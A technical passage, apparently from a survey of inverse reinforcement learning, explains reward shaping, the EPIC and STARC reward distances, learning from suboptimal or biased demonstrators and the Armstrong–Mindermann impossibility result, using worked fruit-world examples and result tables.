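[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. In an endless task with a bounded potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount.

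In the fruit world, let Φ be −10 for the apple state and 0 for the banana state. The shaped reward is then 2 for going from an apple to another apple, 10 for going from an apple to a banana, −8 for going from a banana to an apple, and 0 for going from a banana to another banana. A is still the better choice in both states, even though this looks like the reward of someone who wants to swap apples for bananas. In the apple state, choosing A over B raises the probability that the next fruit is an apple by 0.6, which lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. But the shaped reward also makes the apple state worth 10 more than the banana state from then on, which gives A an advantage of 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The net advantage is 0.6, the same as before shaping.

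A softmax demonstrator doesn't reveal the difference either. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, and this term cancels in the softmax formula. The two rewards therefore produce the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish them.

### EPIC and STARC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which is designed to ignore these harmless differences. The calculation has three steps.

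The first removes shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for leaving state x, with the action and the next state drawn at random from fixed distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Each reward is replaced by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

For the true fruit reward, m is 0.5 in both states. The step from an apple to a banana becomes 0 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = −0.5. For the shaped reward, m is 6 for the apple state and −4 for the banana state, so m̄ is 1. The same step becomes 10 − 3.6 − 6 − 0.9 = −0.5. The two rewards also give equal values for each of the other steps.

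The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes any difference in scale. The third step turns the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on hand-written rewards, some of which were equivalent, and on rewards learned in a simulated maze. Rewards learned from true reward values or from comparisons between trajectories had small EPIC distances from the true reward, and policies trained on them did well in that maze and in one with a different layout. Rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had large distances. Policies trained on them did well in the original maze but failed in the new one, which testing only in the original maze would not have revealed.

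EPIC doesn't use the dynamics of the environment, so it counts some differences that can't affect behaviour in that environment. Suppose the learner recovers a "button reward" of 0.8 for pressing A and 0.2 for pressing B, whichever fruit comes out. On the original machine, each button has the same expected reward as under the true reward, but the EPIC distance is 0.45 if the transitions come from an agent that presses buttons at random.

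Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, called STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison), that treats these two rewards as equivalent. One version first picks a fixed policy, such as tossing a coin, and works out its value V in every state. It then replaces the reward by

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where the average is over the next states that the real dynamics produce. This is how much better or worse an action is than the fixed policy's average. In the fruit world, it is 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B under the true reward, the shaped reward and the button reward. The second step divides all these numbers by their overall size, to remove the scale. The third measures the ordinary distance between the results.

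A STARC distance provably bounds the worst-case regret in a given environment from above and below. Regret is the true return lost by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the recovered reward, as a share of the range of possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. In tests on small random environments with known rewards, where regret could be calculated, the best STARC distances tracked it more closely than EPIC did.

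Which distance is preferable depends on whether the environment will stay the same. If someone rewires the machine so that A brings bananas, the button reward still favours A. These are the scores for four recovered rewards, when the truth is 1 per apple:

| Recovered reward | Plain correlation | EPIC | STARC | EVD, original machine | EVD, rewired machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
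| Shaped, as above | −0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 per banana | −1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The correlations and EPIC distances use transitions from the random button-presser. The STARC distances use the original machine's dynamics and are scaled to run from 0 to 1. With the rewired machine's dynamics, the button reward's STARC distance would be 1.

Researchers still report plain correlations. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on three mazes and three robot tasks. The methods' average Pearson correlations with the true reward ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, and their own method had the highest. Correlation ignores scale and constant offsets, but it can be negative for a reward that leads to perfect behaviour, as the second row of the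 table shows, so a low correlation is weak evidence of failure.

Their method has the same problem. It learns from the demonstrations how value changes from one action to another, which leaves an unknown offset in each state. It fills in the offsets by assuming that states with no way out have a value of zero and by preferring small offsets and small rewards elsewhere. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues removed this step. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the mazes and a simulated kitchen, which tests more directly whether the rewards are useful.

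### Sparse and dense rewards

Shaping can turn a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere, into a dense one that gives feedback at every step. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal becomes easier to learn from if the potential rises towards the goal. A perfect planner does equally well with either reward, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm may never find the goal with the sparse one.

Ni and colleagues tested a recovered reward in a simulated six-by-six room. They specified the demonstrated behaviour directly, as an equal chance of being anywhere in the room, rather than building a demonstrator with a policy. The recovered reward increased with distance from the starting corner. They then used it as the potential in a new task with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards along the way. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly on this task, and adding the potential improved the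 result over a range of settings.

This complicates tests that train a new policy on a recovered reward. Two equivalent rewards can get different scores because one is easier to learn from, and the experimenter might blame the inverse reinforcement learner for a failure to train the new policy well. The problem doesn't arise in small gridworlds, where the planner can find the optimal policy exactly.

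A good result is easier to interpret on larger tasks. Ni and colleagues built demonstrators for four simulated walking and running robots by training them with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their learner, f-IRL, received one trajectory for each robot. Policies trained from scratch on its rewards got 82 to 102 percent of the demonstrator's return. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was tested on one of the robots, and a policy trained on its reward got about −3 percent.

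### How fast the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a tighter bound on the learner's excess loss when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Excess loss is how much worse the learned reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour than the best reward in its class. The learner assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, while the new one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

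They prove the same rate for the squared error in the reward's weights, so four times the data halves the error itself. They also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the learner's assumptions are correct.

But this isn't the ordinary distance between weights. If θ is the vector of true weights and θ̂ the recovered one, the squared error is

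(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ)

where the matrix H measures how sharply the learner's loss rises as the weights move away from θ. Changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour, such as shaping, don't affect the loss, so they count for nothing. The error can therefore go to zero while the recovered reward stays far from the true one.

The guarantee also covers learners with wrong assumptions, but θ is then the best-fitting set of weights instead of the true one. The learner that assumed β = 1 when the demonstrator had β = 5 would quickly become confident that an apple is worth 5.

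### Demonstrators who each know one shortcut

Most of these methods assume that the demonstrator follows an optimal plan, either exactly or with random mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask whether a learner can recover the reward from several demonstrators who are all systematically bad.

Their method doesn't model how the demonstrators choose. Each demonstrator k comes with a number ε_k, an upper limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. The learner discards any reward under which the shortfall would be larger:

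best return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ ε_k

The feasible reward set contains the rewards compatible with every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The true reward stays in the set as long as the limits are correct.

They prove two guarantees. The first is that the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits are tight. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to its limit under a correct reward and would exceed that limit under the wrong one. This condition doesn't need any near-optimal behaviour, and many poor demonstrators can meet it if each is competent at something different. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which the first guarantee's bound is arbitrarily small, but maximum-entropy and ranking-based learners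 keep a fixed amount of error.

For the experiment, they built a 20-by-20 grid with a terminal state in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and otherwise followed the best policy for a grid without any. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The learner saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and ε_k was always 0.1. Averaged over 20 random maps, the errors were:

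| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy learner barely improves in the last row because it tends to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and in any given place most of the 20 ignore the portal.

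These errors measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible return under the recovered reward, which reverses the comparison made by the usual expected value difference. A reward that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score of 0, since every policy is optimal for it. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing such a reward by picking the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. Still, an expected value difference would have shown more directly whether the result was usable.

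A smaller test used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five scripted demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. With all five demonstrators, the feasible-set learner ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent across the different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50 percent that a constant reward would get.

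The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows ε_k for a human demonstrator. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it. If it is too low, the learner may discard the true reward.

### Using a reward after the dynamics change

Following an earlier experiment, Ni and colleagues used a simulated four-legged ant to test whether a recovered reward remains useful when the dynamics change. The demonstrator ran forward on all four legs, and the learner then had to control an ant with two legs disabled. A copied policy scored −29.9. Policies trained on three different recovered rewards scored much higher, between 130 and 146, but still less than half of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

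Ni and colleagues' learner considers only rewards that depend solely on the state, which rules out mistakes like the button reward. They show that if the true reward also depends solely on the state, their method can recover it up to a constant. But applying this result to a person requires assuming that the person's reward has this form.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines a statistical problem that remains after one has settled on such an assumption. In its sepsis simulator, with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, the learner fixes the reward for giving no treatment and estimates the others relative to it. The experimenters then changed the patients' dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the target policy. A two-step learner estimated the reward first and then planned with it, while a joint learner did both at once. With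 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports these errors for the two learners and a variant of the joint one:

| Learner | Regret in the new environment | Squared error in state values | Squared error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Joint | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Joint, starting from the two-step answer | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

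The joint learner predicts state values in the new environment far better, but its policy is only about 2 percent better. The third learner's reward error is almost four times the second's, but their regret is the same.

A different approach is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. Someone who picks A on the original machine and B on the rewired one must care about fruit rather than buttons. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. It lets the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward.

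They prove that after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. A new environment may add a loss that more demonstrations from the old ones can't remove, because the new one depends on parts of the reward that didn't affect behaviour in the old ones.

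The demonstrator in their experiments was the optimal policy for the true reward plus a bonus for varied choices, recalculated for each environment. The learner knew the size of this bonus. In one test, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, and gave each learner 100 trajectories. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. These are the results, multiplied by 100:

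| Learner | Trained on evenly different environments | Trained on unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward recovery, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, planning with the recovered reward did worse in new environments than copying the policy. The learner has to guess the parts of the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal, and planning with a wrong guess can be worse than not planning at all. Recovering a reward did better than copying only when the learner saw several environments. Choosing those environments carefully made little difference when they were all about equally different from each other, because none was especially informative.

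The version without a warm-up did slightly better, although the proof requires one. In a second test, on 100 random seven-by-seven mazes with three goals of different value, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, so the learner could infer that no reachable square was worth more than any other.

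## Simulated people with known planning biases

Most of the demonstrators described so far have been optimal, apart from random mistakes or gaps in what they knew. People also make systematic mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random mistakes can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

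Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied planning biases in *Human irrationality* by simulating planners that had them. They argue that asking people for their rewards wouldn't help much, because interpreting the answers also requires assumptions about people's biases.

### One change to the Bellman update

An optimal planner can work out the value of each state by value iteration. It starts with a guess V₀, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

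V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

The update picks the best action, averages over what might happen next, and adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state. A person can get any of these steps wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan built eight biased planners by changing one step at a time:

| Bias | Part that changes | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (softmax) | Maximum over actions | Σ_a x_a exp(βx_a) / Σ_a exp(βx_a), where x_a is the value of action a |
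| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′)ⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′) exp(ω[R(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion (prospect bias) | Reward | log(1 + x) for a gain of x, −c log(1 + x) for a loss of x |
| Attention to extremes | Sum of reward and future value | max{R, (1 − α)R + αV_i(s′)} |
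| Myopic discounting | Discount factor | A smaller γ |
| Short planning horizon | Number of updates | Stop after h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | [R + V_i(s′)] / [1 + kV_i(s′)] |

The noisy planner also chooses its actions with the softmax formula, while the others take the action that looks best to them. A number sets the strength of each bias. For example, a planner with n = 1 or ω = 0 has the right probabilities and is optimal.

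In the fruit world, where A brings an apple 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, an optimist with ω = 1 believes the chances are 92 and 40 percent. A demonstrator with an illusion of control and n = 2 believes they are 94 and 6 percent. Suppose both choose by softmax with β = 5. A learner that is given β but models both demonstrators as using the true probabilities would estimate an apple's value at 0.85 for the optimist and 1.47 for the other, when the true value is 1 for both.

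Loss aversion can reverse a choice. A bet with a 60 percent chance of winning 1 and a 40 percent chance of losing 1 is worth 0.2 on average. With c = 2, a gain of 1 feels like 0.69 and a loss of 1 feels like −1.39, so the bet feels like −0.14 and the demonstrator turns it down.

### A reward that good planning hides

Biases might seem to make a demonstrator's reward harder to infer, but they can make it easier.

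In one example, a demonstrator stands at a fork in a path. A banana is immediately to the left, and an apple is two steps further away on the right. The walk ends when the demonstrator reaches either fruit. The learner is given the apple's value of 4 and assigns equal probability to the banana being worth 0 or 1.

With γ = 0.9, the apple is worth 0.9² × 4 = 3.24 at the fork. An optimal demonstrator goes right whether a banana is worth 0 or 1, so no number of walks can show which value is correct. A myopic demonstrator with γ = 0.4 values the apple at 0.4² × 4 = 0.64, so it goes left if a banana is worth 1 and right if a banana is worth 0. If the learner is given γ = 0.4, it can infer the banana's value from a single walk.

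Chan, Critch and Dragan looked for this effect in 20 random decision processes with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state had two possible next states, with random probabilities. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each state's reward had four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each candidate, so approximation error could not explain a poor result.

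They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, averaged over rewards and demonstrations. If all 64 candidate rewards are initially equally likely, a learner that ignores the demonstrations scores ln 64 = 4.16 nats. A learner with the correct model of the demonstrator can't do worse than this on average, because its average log loss equals its average remaining uncertainty about the reward, which the demonstrations can't increase.

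When the learner had the correct model and enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than an optimal demonstrator. The advantage was largest with 30 steps. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and softmax noise with β = 10.

These results use the best setting for each bias. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the results don't show that a typical amount of bias helps. The label "illusion of control" is misleading for the second-best planner, which underestimates its control. With n = 0.1, it treats an 80 percent chance as about 53 percent.

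The results were similar on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. An optimal demonstrator always took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was 0 or 1. A demonstrator that planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was worth 1. In another case, the optimal action next to a hole was to move away from it, whichever of two rewards was larger. An optimistic demonstrator risked the hole and headed for the larger reward, so an observer could tell which reward was larger.

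Chan, Critch and Dragan also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned, and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. Ignoring the demonstrations would score ln 4 = 1.386. A second algorithm estimated the weights of the whole reward directly:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return from planning with the estimate |
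|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means the weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 is optimal. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, which gave the learner almost no information. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake the car in front when they cared enough about speed. This was informative but is a dangerous way to demonstrate driving. The second algorithm's results also look somewhat better than they should, because the search for the weights started from the true ones.

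### Why random mistakes carry information

Softmax noise can help for a different reason. In the fruit world, an optimal demonstrator picks A whether an apple is worth 1, 2 or 100. A softmax demonstrator picks B less often the more an apple is worth, because the mistake loses more reward. This is why the learner in the earlier example could infer that an apple was worth 1.

Chan, Critch and Dragan prove a general version of this result. In their example, one action is worth a positive whole number θ and the other is worth 0. The optimal policy is the same for every θ, so it contains no information about θ, but the softmax policy is different for each θ and so identifies it exactly.

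The proof assumes that the learner knows β and the demonstrator's exact policy, but estimating that policy closely can take a lot of data. With β = 5, a demonstrator picks B about once in 404 choices if an apple is worth 2 and once in 8,104 if it is worth 3, so telling these values apart takes hundreds of choices or more. A lower β would make mistakes more frequent and the values easier to tell apart, but only up to a point, because completely random choices don't depend on the values.

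The size of θ matters mainly when the environment changes. Chan, Critch and Dragan construct a case in which choosing well under a range of new dynamics requires knowing θ exactly.

They suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task. They didn't test this, and it would help only if the learner had a good model of how the trained people behave.

### What a wrong model costs

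To find out how much the correct model matters, Chan, Critch and Dragan gave the biased demonstrations to a learner that assumed softmax noise with β = 10. The wrong model reduced the learner's accuracy by much more than accuracy varied between biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

The fork shows how this can happen. Suppose a banana might also be worth 4, which makes three equally likely values. Ignoring the demonstrations then scores ln 3 = 1.10. The demonstrator is myopic with γ = 0.4, but the learner assumes γ = 0.9 and softmax noise with β = 1. If a banana is worth 1, the demonstrator takes it every time. Under the learner's assumptions, the demonstrator is giving up an apple worth 3.24, so each walk multiplies the odds of a value of 4 against the true value of 1 by about seven. After ten walks, the learner gives the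 true value a probability of about 3 in a billion.

Averaged over the three possible values, the learner's log loss after ten walks is 6.7, compared with 0.46 if it had the correct model. With the wrong model, more data increases the loss by making the learner more confident.

An approximately correct model may be enough. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than one that assumed softmax noise. The same was true when the demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed a low discount factor, or vice versa. At the fork, a learner that assumes any positive γ below 0.5 makes exactly the same inferences as one given the true value of 0.4.

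*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two less encouraging theoretical results. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a learner with the wrong model of behaviour almost always infers an incorrect reward. A learner that assumes softmax noise still gets the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often, but the myopic demonstrator at the fork doesn't take them most often when a banana is worth 1. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters.

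These results concern the parameters or the set of optimal policies, and they allow for worst cases. The experiments with approximate models used small, discrete worlds and averaged the results across them. The two sets of findings can both be true, but the experiments are weak evidence that an approximate model would be safe for a robot arm.

### Why behaviour can't separate the planner from the reward

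If the type of bias matters so much, the obvious next step is to infer it together with the reward. One obstacle is the case of the person who prefers bananas but reliably chooses badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward can fit the behaviour, even if the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the environment.

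The proof takes one line. For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy, namely the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. In the fruit world, "always A" therefore has many explanations:

| What the demonstrator wants | How the demonstrator plans |
|---|---|
| Apples | Chooses the best policy |
| Nothing | Presses A regardless of the reward |
| To press A | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
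| To avoid pressing A | Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To avoid apples | Chooses the worst policy |

Watching an apple-lover use a rewired machine as well doesn't settle whether they want apples, because someone who wants to avoid apples but chooses the worst policy for doing so would behave the same way on both machines.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show a limit on how well a cautious learner can do if it seeks a policy that is acceptable under every reward. For any policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the demonstrator might like either apples or bananas. Always choosing the wrong button loses 6 in expected return, while tossing a coin loses 3 under both rewards, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

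Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a demonstrator's reward by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when many explanations fit. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any planner and reward that explain the policy produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into "presses A regardless of the reward". This silly explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest possible one. Swapping a planner and reward for their opposites also takes very little code, so preferring simple explanations doesn't establish whether the demonstrator likes or hates apples.

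They also argue that the sensible explanation of a real person is longer than the silly ones, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. One study they cite found that irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person can change their mind, so there may be no short rule for extracting the "right" account from behaviour.

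This last step is a conjecture. The proof shows only that simplicity doesn't reliably favour the sensible explanation, not that it always favours a silly one. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

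People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. An experimenter who simulates demonstrators can check whether such an assumption leads to the true reward, but only for demonstrators that satisfy it.

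### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might make the problem solvable. One is that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. The other is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They combined each with the assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. (That assumption isn't enough alone, since someone who always chooses the worst policy also plans in the same way everywhere.)

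The study built six demonstrators for random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal, and a myopic one planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome and took risky shortcuts, while an underconfident one underestimated that probability and took long detours.

The other two discounted hyperbolically, which can cause changes of mind. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The naive demonstrator doesn't expect to change its mind, so it sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated demonstrator expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the smaller reward. Shah and colleagues also made a softmax version of each of the six, making twelve in total.

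The learner represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either the planner or the reward to match the demonstrator's policy. The two algorithms used this in different ways:

- Algorithm 1 received 7,000 policies with their rewards and trained the planner on them. It then kept the planner fixed and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.
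- Algorithm 2 received 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a softmax one, and used it without adjusting it to the demonstrator. They also inferred rewards with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The score was the true return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages:

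| Learner | Optimal demonstrator | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87.3 | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes softmax noise | 73.9 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 98.1 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

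Across all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner did better than assuming one. But it didn't help much with the biases alone. For demonstrators without noise, both algorithms did about as well as the same network with a fixed assumption of optimality. The exact planner, which ignored the biases, did about 9 points better than any of these three.

Errors in the network explain most of this gap. The learner infers the reward by working backwards through the planner, so it can mistake an error in the planner for a feature of the reward. Each layer of the network also passes information only to nearby squares, so ten rounds may be too few to reach a distant reward on a grid of this size. The biases often did little harm, because a learner that assumes optimality can still identify the best square if a biased demonstrator eventually reaches it.

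Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural planner loses more performance than learning the bias gains. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise but not for noisy ones, for which the exact planner averaged only 48.1 percent. For the plain softmax demonstrator, the exact planner scored 8.7 percent and Algorithm 1 scored 91.4 percent. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allows for noise, so it doesn't show how much of Algorithm 1's advantage came from learning about noise rather than bias.

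Algorithm 2 needed the assumption of near-optimality. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, its score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrator would do after the walls moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions correctly. The exact planner predicted 25.7 percent, though it recovered a far better reward. (High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good.) This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The network without initial training found a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour well, but the reward was useless for planning.

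Schwarzer and colleagues left out the planner and trained a network to predict the reward directly from a demonstrator's policy, using 5,000 examples with known rewards. On the same twelve types of demonstrator, the network always did at least as well as Algorithm 1, and came close to the maximum. They suspect its advantage comes from not having to learn a planner and then work backwards through it.

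The same idea worked for simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. There were 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

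Smaller datasets were often inadequate. When the demonstrator circled a point away from the goal, the result for the pick-up task fell from 78 percent with the full dataset to 2 percent with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. Some inferred rewards also had loopholes in places that the labelled states didn't cover.

Learning from known rewards avoids the impossibility result because the rewards provide information that behaviour doesn't. An experimenter can easily get thousands of known rewards for simulated demonstrators. With people, the experimenter has to tell them what to aim for, then assume that they have the same biases when they pursue their own goals.

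### Fitting the amount of noise

A simpler option is to keep the softmax model and estimate only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared this with two alternatives in gridworlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The default learner assumed β = 1. The fitted learner first watched a demonstrator act five times under each of four known rewards, then chose the β that best explained this behaviour. The oracle knew the true β. Each learner then inferred an unknown reward from five new demonstrations.

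When the demonstrators followed the softmax model, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle. The fitted learner did much better than the default when the demonstrators were very noisy. Underestimating β reduced the default's performance less than overestimating it did.

This happens because a learner that assumes a high β treats mistakes as overly strong evidence about the reward. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that a demonstrator in the fruit world is equally likely to prefer apples by 1 or bananas by 1, and an apple-lover presses B once by mistake. A learner that assumes β = 1 still gives the true preference a probability of 35 percent, but one that assumes β = 10 gives it only 0.25 percent. In general, Ghosal and colleagues show that the probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes,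 the true reward remains one of the best explanations for any assumed β, so assuming too low a β does less harm.

They then used demonstrators with systematic biases, who chose by softmax with β = 1 on top of the bias. For these demonstrators, the oracle knew the bias as well:

| Bias | Did fitting β help? |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Yes |
| Attention to extremes | Yes |
| Optimism or pessimism | No |

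Even when fitting β helped, it often left a large gap to the oracle. For myopic demonstrators, the best β was similar whatever their reward, so a value fitted on the known rewards also suited the unknown one. For optimistic demonstrators, the best β varied much more with the reward. A stable β and a good fit don't guarantee success, however. The softmax model could closely fit the behaviour of very myopic demonstrators (γ = 0.1), but it did so about equally well with many different rewards.

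A test with seven people gave similar results. They controlled an agent in a gridworld with slippery movement and compared pairs of trajectories. The experimenters assigned five rewards, fitted β on four and tested the learner on the fifth. Fitting β improved the results for the difficult demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

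*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that underestimating β is safer. It tested its Bayesian method in gridworlds with demonstrators that ranged from random to optimal. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true value. A low β limits how much the learner concludes from a few choices, and this limit helps less as the data grows.

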